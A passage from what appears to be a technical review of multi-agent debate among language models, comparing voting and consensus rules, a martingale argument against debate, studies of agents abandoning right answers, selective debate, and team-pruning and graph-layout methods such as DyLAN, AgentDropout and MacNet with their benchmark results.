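A debate also needs a rule for reaching a final answer. Kaesberg and colleagues compared seven such rules while keeping the rest of the set-up fixed. Three agents, all using the same Llama 3 model but with different expert personas, discussed each question. Under the three consensus rules, each agent says whether it agrees with the previous message, and the discussion stops when more than half, more than two thirds, or all of the agents agree. Under the four voting rules, the agents discuss for three rounds, then each agent casts a single vote, ranks the proposed solutions, divides 25 points among them, or approves as many as it likes.

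In the main result, voting scores 13.2 points higher on reasoning tasks and consensus scores 2.8 points higher on knowledge tasks. These figures come from the 8-billion-parameter model, and the results for the 70-billion-parameter model are less clear. The table averages the voting rules and the consensus rules separately, leaving out approval voting. SQuAD 2.0 tests reading comprehension, StrategyQA asks questions that need several steps of reasoning, and MuSR consists of murder mysteries.

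| | 8B: voting | 8B: consensus | 70B: voting | 70B: consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 51.7 | 54.0 | 73.8 | 72.7 |
| MMLU-Pro | 31.1 | 36.0 | 54.6 | 57.2 |
| GPQA | 29.7 | 31.0 | 44.6 | 45.2 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 56.7 | 43.6 | 69.9 | 56.4 |
| StrategyQA | 58.6 | 58.4 | 80.5 | 79.5 |
| MuSR | 54.8 | 28.4 | 59.6 | 60.9 |

The largest gap, on MuSR, is mostly an artefact. Kaesberg and colleagues explain that the small model often failed to follow the prompt in the consensus condition. With the larger model, the gap disappears, and the average advantage of voting on reasoning tasks falls to 4.4 points, nearly all of it from SQuAD 2.0. The advantage of consensus on knowledge tasks falls to 0.7 points. On most of the six tests, one call to the larger model with chain-of-thought prompting did at least as well as the debates.

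Approval voting failed because it depends on agents rejecting some solutions, and these agents tended to approve every one. As a result, 59% of the small model's MMLU debates reached the last permitted round, most of them without a decision.

A judge can also settle debates that end without consensus. *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (2025), a survey of debate designs, describes experiments by Xiong and colleagues in which a judge did better than a majority vote at resolving such debates. This is compatible with the evidence of judges' weaknesses, since a vote among agents that remain split gives little indication of which answer is right.

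Kaesberg and colleagues also compared adding agents with adding rounds. On StrategyQA, accuracy rose slightly as the number of agents increased from one to ten, with three rounds of discussion. It fell slightly as the number of rounds increased from one to ten, with three agents. Both curves are uneven, but longer discussions did sometimes drift from the question.

Larger gains came from having agents work independently at the start. In the default set-up, agents speak in turn, so the first proposal influences all the others. Having every agent draft its own solution before the discussion improved results by up to 3.3 points. Collective Improvement, a method that also limits communication, improved them by up to 7.4 points. In this method, each agent first answers alone and then sees all the other solutions at once, which is close to Du and colleagues' original approach.

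### Why an exchange may not raise accuracy

Choi and colleagues give a mathematical reason to expect little from debate. In their model, an agent holds a positive weight for each possible answer, and the probability that it gives an answer equals that answer's share of the total weight. The weights define a Dirichlet distribution, from which the agent draws a set of probabilities that it then uses to draw its answer. After each round, the agent reads its own answer and those of the agents it is connected to, and adds 1 to an answer's weight for every agent that gave it.

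Suppose the right answer has weight a out of a total weight S, so that the agent's belief in it is p = a/S. If the agent reads n answers and each is right with probability p, its expected belief afterwards is

(a + np) / (S + n) = (pS + np) / (S + n) = p.

A *martingale* is a sequence of random values in which the expected next value, given everything so far, equals the present one. The standard example is a gambler's money in a series of fair bets, which goes up and down but on average stays the same.

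For example, suppose three identical agents each give weight 3 to the right answer and weight 2 to the only wrong answer, so each has a 60% chance of being right. All three then read the same three answers.

| Right answers among the three | Probability | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 21.6% | 6/8 = 75% |
| 2 | 43.2% | 5/8 = 62.5% |
| 1 | 28.8% | 4/8 = 50% |
| 0 | 6.4% | 3/8 = 37.5% |

In this model, the average belief after debate is still 60%, so each agent is as accurate as before. A vote over the first answers is right 64.8% of the time, but a vote after the exchange is right 64.2% of the time, because the agents have all read the same answers and their mistakes coincide more often.

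The theorem requires the answers an agent reads to be right, on average, as often as its own. Identical agents that all read one another meet this condition, but agents in a ring or a line may not. For a fully connected team of different agents, Choi and colleagues prove a similar result about the group's combined belief if every agent starts with the same total weight.

The assumption about how agents learn from one another matters more. Agents in the model count answers and ignore the reasons for them, so a sound proof has the same influence as a careless guess. People who expect debate to work do so because they think good reasons are more persuasive than bad ones, and the model excludes that possibility. The theorem describes only what happens when right and wrong solutions are equally persuasive, so it can't settle whether debate works. Experiments have to determine whether right solutions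 are more persuasive in practice.

Choi and colleagues used five agents in their own experiments. In the debates in the table, the agents answered and then revised their answers twice, which took 15 calls per question, while the vote took five. The task in HellaSwag is to choose the most plausible continuation of a text, and the task in HH-RLHF is to choose which of two responses people preferred.

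| | Qwen: one agent | Qwen: debate | Qwen: vote | Llama: one agent | Llama: debate | Llama: vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 81.4% | 76.0% | 99.0% | 73.2% | 82.0% | 89.0% |
| GSM8K | 87.1% | 88.7% | 94.0% | 73.9% | 79.3% | 87.3% |
| Professional medicine | 78.7% | 80.5% | 79.4% | 74.4% | 78.7% | 82.0% |
| Formal logic | 49.1% | 55.6% | 54.0% | 37.9% | 52.4% | 51.6% |
| HellaSwag | 78.8% | 80.3% | 80.3% | 62.7% | 67.7% | 69.3% |
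| CommonsenseQA | 81.5% | 85.7% | 83.0% | 67.7% | 72.7% | 78.0% |
| HH-RLHF | 47.7% | 49.7% | 48.7% | 44.4% | 52.3% | 49.7% |

Voting had the higher average for both models, but with Qwen its whole lead came from arithmetic and GSM8K. On the other five tests, debate did as well as voting or slightly better. Each test had between 100 and 300 questions, so differences of one or two points mean little, and the HH-RLHF scores are close to what guessing would produce. With three GPT-4 agents, voting and debate scored almost the same on four of these tests.

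The evidence for the martingale is mixed. On the formal logic questions, Choi and colleagues repeated single rounds of sparse debate five times, and the agents' mean accuracy before and after never differed by more than 2.3 points. But over five rounds of full debate on the same questions, Qwen's mean accuracy fell from 49.4% to 40.5%. The arithmetic results fit the theory less well. A single Qwen agent scored 81.4%, while the agents' mean accuracy in the first debate round was 54.0%. If that round follows the independent answers, as the numbering suggests, most of the loss happened in the first exchange. Under a martingale, mean accuracy should stay the same on average, so wrong answers seem to have been more persuasive than right ones.

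### Replacing the other agents' answers

An agent's accuracy might change in a debate because of what the others wrote, because its context became longer, or because it had another attempt. *The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) separated these effects by running teams of ten identical agents for three rounds under three conditions. In the debate condition, each agent read answers and short rationales from the nine others. In one control, a program replaced that text with rationales for unrelated problems. In the other, each agent saw only its own previous answer and a request to revise it. All three conditions ended with a vote.

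The tests were GSM-Hard, which has school math word problems with unusually large numbers, and a set of difficult MMLU subjects such as college physics and formal logic. The last two columns give the probabilities that, from one round to the next, an agent abandoned a right answer or corrected a wrong one.

| | Debate | Unrelated text | Own answer only | Right to wrong | Wrong to right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
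| GSM-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 58.8% | 63.2% | 61.0% | 6.9% | 18.8% |
| GSM-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 20.7% | 31.3% | 48.3% | 70.0% | 10.7% |
| GSM-Hard, Llama-3.1-8B | 39.3% | 40.3% | 41.0% | 10.9% | 8.0% |
| Hard MMLU, Qwen2.5-7B | 60.7% | 65.0% | 66.7% | 12.9% | 18.9% |
| Hard MMLU, Ministral-3-8B | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% | 14.8% | 17.7% |
| Hard MMLU, Llama-3.1-8B | 45.0% | 43.7% | 47.7% | 21.4% | 15.8% |

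Debate was less accurate than solitary revision in all six cases. Qwen's GSM-Hard result covers more than 1,000 problems, but the other five cover only 100 each, and Bertalanič and Fortuna found no significant difference for Llama on either test. Still, the consistent direction of the results is hard to reconcile with the idea that debate works because of other agents' reasoning. For Qwen on GSM-Hard, reasoning about unrelated problems was more useful than reasoning about the problem being solved.

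Ministral's collapse on GSM-Hard has more than one cause. Adding unrelated rationales to the context lowered accuracy by 17 points compared with solitary revision, which suggests that the extra text alone interfered with revision. Replacing them with the other agents' rationales lowered accuracy by another 11 points. At least one agent still had the right answer on 53.0% of the problems, but the vote returned it on only 20.7% because too few agents gave it.

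The switching rates are easy to misread. Bertalanič and Fortuna call an exchange constructive when an agent corrects wrong answers at a higher rate than it abandons right ones, and then blame the final vote when the team does badly anyway. But the two rates apply to different numbers of agents. If a share a of the agents is right, v is the rate at which they abandon right answers and r is the rate at which they correct wrong ones, an exchange raises accuracy only when

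(1 − a)r > av, which is the same as a < r / (r + v).

For Qwen on the hard MMLU questions, the break-even point is 18.9 / (18.9 + 12.9), or about 59%. At these rates, an exchange helps a team if fewer than 59% of its agents are right. If more are right, more agents switch from right to wrong than from wrong to right, even though r is larger than v. This may explain much of the loss without any fault in the voting.

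Debate also used between 2.2 and 3.4 times as many tokens as solitary revision, mostly because agents had to read so much. On GSM-Hard, Qwen used 18,240 tokens per problem in debate and 5,396 when each agent revised alone. Having each agent read only two others instead of nine didn't help Qwen beat solitary revision on either test. On GSM-Hard, agents that read two others still adopted the most common answer they had seen 69.4% of the time, compared with 73.4% when they read all nine.

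The experiment has limits. The agents received only about the first 140 tokens of each rationale, which may omit the step that would have changed their answers. The program also listed the most confident agents first, which may have encouraged imitation, and all the models were small. The results are strong evidence against unguided debate among small identical models, but weaker evidence against exchanging full solutions between capable ones.

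### Agents talked out of right answers

Wynn and colleagues examined whether stronger agents can keep weaker ones from making mistakes. They tested ten different teams of three agents, drawn from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on CommonsenseQA, MMLU and GSM8K. A vote after two rounds of revision was less accurate than a vote over the first answers in 21 of the 30 comparisons, including all ten on CommonsenseQA.

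The worst results came from weak teams, such as one Llama agent and two Mistral agents, whose accuracy on MMLU fell from 40.0% to 28.0% after debate. With three GPT-4o-mini agents, debate changed the score by less than one point on every test. Two GPT-4o-mini agents with one Mistral agent lost between 0.4 and 2.2 points, which is within the margin of error. A team with one agent of each kind improved by 5.6 points on MMLU and 3.4 on GSM8K. Debate can therefore help a team that includes a weak agent, but a majority of strong agents doesn't guarantee an improvement.

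More agents switched from a right answer to a wrong one than from a wrong answer to a right one. Like the MMLU break-even point, this partly reflects how many agents were right to begin with. A more informative result is that an agent was most likely to give up a right answer when no other agent shared it, and less likely the more agents did.

Agents' tendency to move towards the majority answer can be reasonable. If the majority is usually right, an agent that disagrees with all the others has good reason to doubt its answer. But this tendency removes the advantage a debate is supposed to have over a vote, which is that a correct minority can win. Wynn and colleagues cite a study by Estornell and Liu that found the same tendency whether or not the majority was right.

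Wynn and colleagues tried to stop agents from abandoning right answers by telling them that they would earn a payoff for each correct answer and should maximize it. The idea came from surveys, where people show less partisan bias on factual questions when they are paid for being right. With this instruction, the agents abandoned right answers about as often as before, and in many cases more often.

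Most of this evidence comes from small or older models. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) tested newer ones, including three versions of GPT-5.6. Two or three agents discussed 50 opinion questions on political and social issues, with instructions to be friendly, neutral or hostile in each reply. The instructions strongly affected what the agents said. Agents reported strong agreement in 71% to 96% of friendly replies, depending on the team, but in only 10% to 19% of hostile ones. But their positions hardly changed, and in every type of team at least 92% of final choices were the same as the initial ones.

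Qian also measured the probabilities that two open models assigned to their chosen options, which barely changed even after another agent objected. One of the models, Qwen3.8-27B, did agree less with its own reasons. In 46 of 55 cases, it kept the same choice, but its most likely rating of its earlier statement fell from complete agreement to agreement with most of it.

These questions have no right answers, so the experiment can't show whether the agents were sensibly firm or merely unresponsive. The agents might also behave differently when a mistake can be demonstrated. But the results show that a lively transcript is poor evidence that any agent has reconsidered. They also suggest that newer models may not change their minds enough, whereas the small models in the earlier experiments talked one another out of right answers. If agents never change their minds, they keep their wrong answers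 as well as their right ones, and the debate returns the same result as a vote while using more computation.

### When every first answer is wrong

The best argument for debate is that it can succeed where neither a vote nor a perfect selector could. Du and colleagues give an example in which ChatGPT and Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, work on this problem: Carla is downloading a 200 GB file at 2 GB per minute. When the download is 40% complete, her computer restarts, which takes 20 minutes, and she has to start the download again from the beginning. How long does it take in total?

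The first 80 GB take 40 minutes, the restart takes 20 and downloading the whole file again takes 100, for a total of 160 minutes. ChatGPT first answered 120 because it counted only the remaining 120 GB after the restart. Bard answered 100 because it subtracted 40 GB instead of 40%. In the second round, ChatGPT kept its 40 minutes for the first part but counted the whole file after the restart, and reached 160. Bard's answer was wrong, but its solution included the correct time for the whole file, 100 minutes, which ChatGPT may have used. On 20 such problems, the two models together solved 17. Working alone, Bard solved 11 and ChatGPT solved 14.

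Twenty problems are too few to establish the size of the effect, and in the example, ChatGPT might have found its mistake on a second attempt without seeing Bard's answer. Bertalanič and Fortuna's results make this plausible. One Qwen agent scored 25.6% on GSM-Hard, while a team whose members revised alone and then voted scored 61.0%. To show that debate corrected an answer, an experiment should also give the same agent the same number of attempts without showing it the other agents' solutions.

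Debate would be much more accurate if agents never abandoned a right answer. Choi and colleagues tested this with an artificial rule that makes an agent keep a right answer once it gives one. With five rounds of revision, the rule raised Qwen's average over the seven tests from 70.8% to 82.9%, compared with 76.9% for a vote over the agents' first answers. But applying the rule requires knowing the right answer, and each of the five agents gets six attempts to find it. Repeated independent sampling might do just as well with the same number of attempts and the same knowledge of the right answer.

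Two other rules don't require knowing the right answer. In one, an agent keeps its answer if it matches the previous round's majority, which raised the average to 75.2%. In the other, an agent adopts the majority answer with 30% probability and otherwise writes a new one, which gave 75.8%. Both rules improved on ordinary debate by making agents follow the majority more closely, but neither average reached that of the initial vote.

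Protecting a minority that is right requires a critic that can tell a flaw from a mere difference of opinion. Liang and colleagues' negative debater is a crude version, since it objects whether or not anything is wrong. According to Wynn and colleagues, Estornell and others instead trained one agent to propose answers and another to criticize them, and such pairs did better on reasoning tests than earlier debates between untrained agents. Training can reward a critic for objections that lead to right answers, so that good reasons become more persuasive than bad ones. A request in a prompt, such as Wynn and colleagues' offer of a payoff, provides no such feedback.

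## Dynamic agent networks that choose their members

In an ordinary debate, every agent takes part in every round, so a weak agent keeps using calls and showing the others its mistakes. In *A Dynamic LLM-Powered Agent Network for Task-Oriented Agent Collaboration*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) proposed DyLAN, a team that changes its membership as it works. DyLAN first runs a trial with a large pool of agents to identify those that contribute most to a type of task. The selected agents then answer the questions, and a ranking model can drop some of them partway through.

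The agents use the same underlying model but usually have different role prompts. For each MMLU subject, DyLAN kept four agents from a pool of seven: a mathematician, a programmer, a lawyer, a historian, an economist, a psychologist and a doctor.

### One layer for each round

Liu and colleagues draw the team as a layered network, similar to a neural network but with agents in place of neurons. Each layer is one round, and an agent that takes part in three rounds appears in three layers. Arrows run from every agent in one layer to every agent in the next. On MMLU and MATH, a full run works as follows:

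1. Four agents answer the question separately.
2. Each agent reads the four answers and writes a new one.
3. A ranking model reads the new answers and picks the best two. The agents that wrote them continue, and the other two drop out.
4. The remaining agents answer in a third round and again in a fourth.
5. The team returns the most common answer in the last layer.

This takes 4 + 4 + 1 + 2 + 2 = 13 calls. Most runs use fewer, because DyLAN stops as soon as more than two thirds of the agents in a layer (at least three out of four) give the same answer.

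The threshold comes from Byzantine fault tolerance, the study of how networked computers can agree when some of them fail in arbitrary ways, such as sending different messages to different recipients. A network needs at least 3p + 1 computers to tolerate p faulty ones, so it needs at least four to tolerate one. Out of N computers, p may never reply, and p of those that do reply may send false messages. The remaining N − 2p replies must outnumber the p false ones, so N must be greater than 3p.

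The theory guarantees that the working computers reach the same decision if no more than p computers are faulty. It doesn't guarantee that the decision is correct, and copies of a language model can easily share a mistake. For example, if four agents each independently have a 60% chance of giving the same wrong answer and a 40% chance of giving the right one, DyLAN stops in the first round with the wrong answer 47.5% of the time and with the right answer 17.9% of the time.

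Agents can therefore agree early on a wrong answer, but more rounds may not correct it. When Liu and colleagues turned off early stopping, every question took 13 calls, yet accuracy fell from 70.5% to 70.1% on MMLU and from 35.7% to 35.0% on MATH.

### Agent importance scores

To choose a team, DyLAN asks each agent in the trial to rate the previous round's answers from 1 to 5. A program rescales each agent's ratings so that they add up to 1. It then works backwards from the last round, where the agents that gave the agreed answer share a score of 1 equally and the others get zero. If wᵢⱼ is the rescaled rating that agent j gives agent i's previous answer, agent i's score for the previous round is

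I₍t−1, i₎ = Σⱼ I₍t, j₎ · wᵢⱼ.

A high rating therefore counts for more when it comes from an agent with a high score. The Agent Importance Score is the sum of an agent's scores over all rounds, Iᵢ = Σₜ I₍t, i₎.

For example, suppose agents A, B and C work on the treasure chest problem for two rounds. A and C answer 595 both times, while B answers 225 and then 560. Two out of three agents agreeing is not more than two thirds, so the team doesn't stop after the first round. In the second round, A and C each score 0.5 and B scores zero. The middle columns show the rescaled ratings of the first-round answers.

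| Agent | Round 2 score | Rating from A | Rating from B | Rating from C | Round 1 score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.45 | 0.95 |
| B | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.90 |

A's first-round score is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.45. If the designer wants the top two agents (k = 2), DyLAN keeps A and C. In practice, it averages the scores over many questions before choosing.

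B's ratings have no effect because B finished outside the majority. If 560 had been the right answer, the calculation would have been the same, and DyLAN would have dropped the only agent that found it. The method needs no answer key, which makes it easy to apply to new tasks, but it can't detect a mistake that the majority shares.

On MMLU, peer ratings may have contributed little to each agent's score. The trial averaged 8.30 calls per question with seven agents, which suggests that most questions ended in the first round, before any agent had an answer to rate. On those questions, the score depends only on whether the agent agreed with the majority.

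Liu and colleagues compared the importance scores from peer ratings with Shapley values, which measure how much a team's accuracy changes on average when an agent joins it. When at least one agent's role matched the subject, the importance scores were closer to the Shapley values than equal scores for every agent would have been. When no role matched, they were slightly further away than equal scores.

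### DyLAN's results with GPT-3.5

The main results come from GPT-3.5, so the scores are out of date. The table gives accuracy, with the average number of calls per question in brackets.

| | One call | Debate | DyLAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 73.2% | not tested | 82.9% (16.85) |
| MMLU | 66.4% | 69.3% (12) | 70.5% (4.39) |
| MATH | 31.6% | 32.4% (8) | 35.7% (7.15) |

On MMLU, DyLAN matched or slightly exceeded debate with about a third as many calls. But it averaged only 4.39 calls per question with four agents, so most questions ended in the first round, before the agents had read one another's answers. For those questions, DyLAN was a vote among four agents with different role prompts. The obvious baseline was an ordinary vote over four or five answers, which Liu and colleagues didn't run on MMLU, MATH or HumanEval.

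The DyLAN paper includes some comparable baselines for other tasks. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, DyLAN found exactly the right product in 42% of 50 tasks with 24.85 calls, while a single agent with self-consistency found it in 36% with 25.75 calls, a difference of three tasks. On HumanEval, the baseline was CodeT, which generates both programs and tests and uses the tests to choose a program. CodeT scored 65.8% with 20 calls, lower than the score from one ordinary call, so it was a weak representative of best-of-N.

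The HumanEval gain of 9.7 points amounts to 16 of 164 problems, and discussion isn't the only possible cause. DyLAN's agents included programmers and reviewers, some with a code interpreter. The system also used tests written by one of the agents to help choose its final program, while the single call had no tools or tests.

The call counts also leave out the trial that selects the team. The trial took 8.30 calls per MMLU question and 23.04 per HumanEval problem. Including it brings the MMLU total to 12.69 calls per question, more than debate used. Liu and colleagues ran the trial on the same questions they later used for testing, but without the answers. When the trial used only a tenth of the HumanEval problems, the selected team still scored 82.3%.

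Liu and colleagues found that selecting a team raised accuracy across all MMLU subjects by one point, from 69.5% to 70.5%. The largest gain, reported as "by up to 25.0%", was in college mathematics, where accuracy rose from 40% to 65%. MMLU has 100 test questions on that subject and they used a fifth of the test set, so the team answered about five more questions correctly out of 20, 13 instead of eight. The selected team consisted of the economist, lawyer, programmer and mathematician.

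*Cut the Crap* (Zhang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) later tested DyLAN with five GPT-4 agents and got mixed results. On MMLU, DyLAN scored 80.2%, below a single GPT-4 call (82.1%) and self-consistency (82.7%). On HumanEval it scored 89.7%, far above a single call (71.7%) and self-consistency (77.3%). But Liu and colleagues had measured 88.4% for a single call to another version of GPT-4, so the size of the HumanEval gain depends heavily on the baseline. *MASLab* (2025), which puts more than 20 multi-agent methods into one codebase, found that differences in evaluation procedure can substantially change how the methods rank.

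### Removing agents and messages

DyLAN makes fewer model calls by dropping agents. A designer can also keep the agents and remove some of the messages between them. Zhang and colleagues randomly deleted 10% to 30% of the links in teams of four GPT-3.5 agents. Accuracy on MMLU didn't fall, and in some cases it rose by up to 2.83%.

AgentPrune uses a few questions with known answers to learn which links between agents to delete. It was tested on GPTSwarm, a system that also learns its communication graph, with five GPT-4 agents. On GSM8K, the cost fell from $234.76 to $57.17, while accuracy rose from 89.7% to 90.6%. On MMLU, the cost fell by about half and accuracy fell by 0.9 points. These savings are large, but the original team was very expensive to run.

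In *AgentDropout*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) removed both agents and the links between them, and let the membership differ from round to round. They used 40 training questions per test to decide what to remove. The table shows averages over six tests with Llama-3-8B.

| | Accuracy | Input tokens | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| One call with chain-of-thought | 65.6% | 76,000 | 102,000 |
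| Full team | 65.7% | 4.7 million | 1.0 million |
| Team without 20% of agents and links | 68.7% | 3.3 million | 839,000 |
| Team without 80% of agents and links | 66.0% | 856,000 | 230,000 |

Removing 80% of the full team's agents and links didn't lower average accuracy on these tests, so most of the team's work was useless. Accuracy also depended on which agents and links were removed. Dropping agents at random instead of by their learned weights gave 66.7%, and dropping links at random gave 66.1%. But even the best team produced about eight times as much output as a single call, enough for a vote over eight separate answers. The study shows that smaller teams can beat larger ones, but it has no voting baseline, so it doesn't show that using a team was worth the extra output.

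Heavy pruning seems to hurt programming more than other tasks. In *Discovering Efficient and Explainable Communication Topologies for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), removing 20% of the agents and 25% of the links raised average accuracy over six tests from 89.6% to 90.7% and reduced token use by a quarter. Removing 40% of the agents lowered the average to 88.7%, largely because accuracy on HumanEval, a programming test, fell by 6.5 points. DyLAN's HumanEval score also fell, from 82.9% to 77.4%, when a team with four agents writing code went from four reviewers to two. A reviewer that finds a bug adds something another programmer may not, whereas agents answering a multiple-choice question mostly duplicate one another's work.

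### Debating only some questions

A team can save more model calls by skipping the debate on questions that don't need one. In *ARMOR-MAD* (2026), K agents based on different models first answer separately, and they debate only if their answers agree too little. A question takes K calls without a debate and K + K × T calls with a debate of T rounds. If three agents debate a quarter of the questions for two rounds, they average 4.5 calls per question, compared with nine if they debate every question.

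*Debate Only When Necessary* (Eo, Moon and colleagues, 2025) describes DOWN, a system that starts with one agent. DOWN averages the probabilities that the model assigned to the tokens of its answer, and accepts the answer if the average exceeds a threshold. Otherwise, two more agents answer, and all three revise their answers after seeing the others' solutions and confidence scores. A vote then decides the final answer. Each question therefore takes either one model call or six.

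On 229 StrategyQA questions, DOWN with Llama-3.1-8B scored 71.2% with 2.53 calls on average. Always debating and never debating (a single call) both scored 70.7%, so DOWN gained one question over each. With Llama-3.3-70B, DOWN scored 82.5% and a single call scored 80.3%, a gain of five questions. But DOWN averaged only 1.07 calls, so it can have debated only about three questions. At least two of the five extra right answers must have come from something else, such as a difference in prompts.

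The main difficulty is that models can be confident in wrong answers. In *iMAD*, Fan, Yoon and Ji (2025) therefore trained a small classifier to decide when to debate. One agent answers, argues for an alternative and states its confidence in both. The classifier then bases its decision on 41 features of the text, including signs of hesitation such as hedging words.

Fan and colleagues ran the system on Gemini 2.0 Flash. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, it scored 82.0% with 1,300 tokens per question, while constant debate scored 81.9% with 4,034. Debate would have corrected the first answer on 11.9% of the questions and spoiled it on 6.6%. The classifier started a debate on 7.1 of the 11.9 percentage points that debate would have corrected, and on 1.7 of the 6.6 it would have spoiled. On MMLU, it started a debate on only 3.4 of the 6.9 points that debate would have corrected, because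 many of the questions were short and factual, and wrong answers to them often sounded confident. A perfect classifier would have scored 88.5% on MedQA, but in practice the system's advantage over constant debate was that it used fewer tokens.

Both studies include self-consistency, but by default they ran their models at a temperature of zero, which makes repeated samples nearly identical. Neither study therefore shows that selective debate beats a vote among varied samples.

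Disagreement among samples is another possible trigger. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi, 2026) compared a vote over three samples with a debate between two agents on 300 MuSiQue questions, which require combining several facts. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Three samples | Questions | Vote right | Debate corrected the vote | Debate spoiled the vote |
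|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the same | 127 | 66 | 17 | 18 |
| Two the same | 99 | 43 | 14 | 17 |
| All different | 74 | 12 | 16 | 2 |

When all three samples differed, debate corrected 16 answers and spoiled only two, but the vote had been right on only 12 of those questions, so there were few correct answers to spoil. Debate corrected between 25% and 28% of the wrong answers in every row. Disagreement therefore helped identify where the vote was probably wrong, but did not help predict whether debate would correct it. Of the 47 debates that corrected an answer, 31 were on questions where at least two samples agreed, and a rule that allows debate only when all three differ would miss them all.

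With that rule, Llama's accuracy was 45.0%, compared with 43.7% for always debating, its better fixed method. Ministral-3-8B's accuracy was 50.7%, compared with 49.0% for always voting. Neither gain was statistically significant. Choosing perfectly between the vote and the debate would have given 56.0% for Llama and 58.0% for Ministral.

Hu and colleagues also tried to find mistakes in unanimous answers. They asked Llama for one reason its answer might be wrong, and then whether to keep or change it. Llama changed all 127 unanimous answers, including the 66 that were right, perhaps because the prompt required an objection. Fan and colleagues also asked for an objection, but their classifier was more selective, perhaps because they trained it on examples of right and wrong answers instead of leaving the decision to the model.

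## Agent graphs, from fixed layouts to learned ones

DyLAN and the pruning methods start with a full team and remove the agents or messages that contribute least. A designer can instead start with the graph, deciding which agents read which other agents' output. The simplest systems use one hand-drawn graph for every question. Later systems learn the graph from examples, and some choose new connections for each question or even each step.

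### Actors on the nodes and critics on the edges

*Scaling Large Language Model-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Qian, Xie and colleagues, 2024) introduces MacNet, a system built to compare graphs of different shapes and sizes. MacNet uses *directed acyclic graphs*, in which every connection (or edge) has a direction and no path leads back to its starting point. Work therefore passes through the graph once, from one end to the other.

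In most agent graphs, the agents are the points, or nodes, and the edges only carry messages. MacNet also puts an agent on every edge. The agent on a node is an actor, which produces a piece of work such as an answer, a program or a story. The agent on an edge is a critic, which tells the next actor what to improve. If an edge runs from actor 1 to actor 2, the work proceeds as follows:

1. Actor 1 writes a program.
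2. The critic reads it and writes instructions for improving it.
3. Actor 2 revises the program according to those instructions.

Each pair can repeat its exchange, up to three times in the experiments. MacNet runs the agents in *topological order*, so an actor starts only after every actor with an edge leading to it has finished. An actor with several incoming edges first merges the versions it receives into one.

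A MacNet has an agent on every edge as well as every node, so a network with n nodes and E edges has n + E agents. It needs at least 2E exchanges, because each edge requires one to get the critic's instructions and one to get the revision. A fully connected network of ten nodes has 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 edges, and therefore 55 agents and at least 90 exchanges. A chain of ten nodes has nine edges, and therefore 19 agents and at least 18 exchanges, a fifth of the fully connected network's minimum.

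This many exchanges would soon fill the context of the agents near the end. If every conversation were passed on whole, the last actor in a large, fully connected network would read about (2m − 1)(i + s)n² / 2 tokens, where n is the number of nodes, i is the length of an instruction, s is the length of the work and m is the maximum number of exchanges between neighbours. MacNet passes on only the finished work from each conversation, which reduces this to about 3m(i + s)n. For example, if instructions take 50 tokens, the work takes 300 and m is 3, the last actor among 50 nodes reads about 158,000 tokens instead of 2.2 million. But later agents don't receive the reasoning behind earlier choices, and in deep graphs they sometimes returned to an earlier version of the work.

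### One model in six layouts

Qian, Xie and colleagues used GPT-3.5 for every method, with about four nodes in each MacNet. In the table, "mesh" is a fully connected graph, "layered" resembles a neural network, and "random" is a mesh with some edges removed at random. Scores on the software task (SRDD) depend on whether the programs are complete, run and match the request. The writing task (CommonGen-Hard) is to write coherent text that includes given concepts.

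| | MMLU | HumanEval | Software | Writing | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One call with chain-of-thought | 35.4 | 61.0 | 72.2 | 61.7 | 57.6 |
| GPTSwarm | 23.7 | 49.7 | 71.0 | 62.2 | 51.6 |
| MacNet, chain | 66.3 | 37.2 | 80.6 | 59.0 | 60.8 |
| MacNet, star | 44.6 | 55.5 | 76.8 | 73.8 | 62.7 |
| MacNet, tree | 34.2 | 48.8 | 80.4 | 77.2 | 60.2 |
| MacNet, mesh | 68.3 | 51.2 | 77.9 | 55.3 | 63.2 |
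| MacNet, layered | 27.8 | 49.4 | 76.2 | 71.8 | 56.3 |
| MacNet, random | 68.8 | 52.4 | 80.5 | 59.1 | 65.2 |

The best layout varied by task. The chain did best on software, perhaps because programming proceeds in steps, and the tree did best on writing. The random graph had the highest average and took about 52% less time than the mesh. Qian, Xie and colleagues suggest that the mesh overloads agents with information, while a few random edges give distant agents a shortcut. They also argue that denser graphs do better, but the chain's average is slightly higher than the tree's.

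Graphs in which work branches out generally did better than the same graphs with their edges reversed, where many drafts meet at one node. Merging several drafts into one seems to be harder than revising a single draft.

On HumanEval, every MacNet layout did worse than one call with chain-of-thought prompting. The chain scored almost 24 points lower, although it needed at least six exchanges. One possible reason is that actors made 93.1% of the changes that critics suggested. Another revision can do little to improve a program that already works, and an actor that follows nearly every suggestion can easily break it.

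The large gains on MMLU are doubtful because the baseline is so low. One call to GPT-3.5 scored 35.4% here, but Liu and colleagues measured 66.4% for one call in their DyLAN experiments, about the same as MacNet's chain. Differences in prompts, model versions or answer extraction could account for much of the apparent benefit. They could also explain why the six layouts, all using the same model, range from 27.8% to 68.8% on multiple-choice questions.

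GPTSwarm's 23.7% on MMLU is stranger still, because random guessing would score about 25% on the test's four-option questions. *GPTSwarm* (Zhuge, Wang and colleagues, 2024) had reported 83.0%, but with the stronger GPT-4-Turbo, so the two scores aren't directly comparable. The weaker model can't explain a score below chance, though, since a team of GPT-3.5 copies can do better than guessing. Something in the set-up probably failed, so a method's score can depend heavily on whether its developers or a rival group runs it.

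The study also increased the number of nodes to 64, and average quality followed an S-shaped curve.

### Mixture-of-Agents

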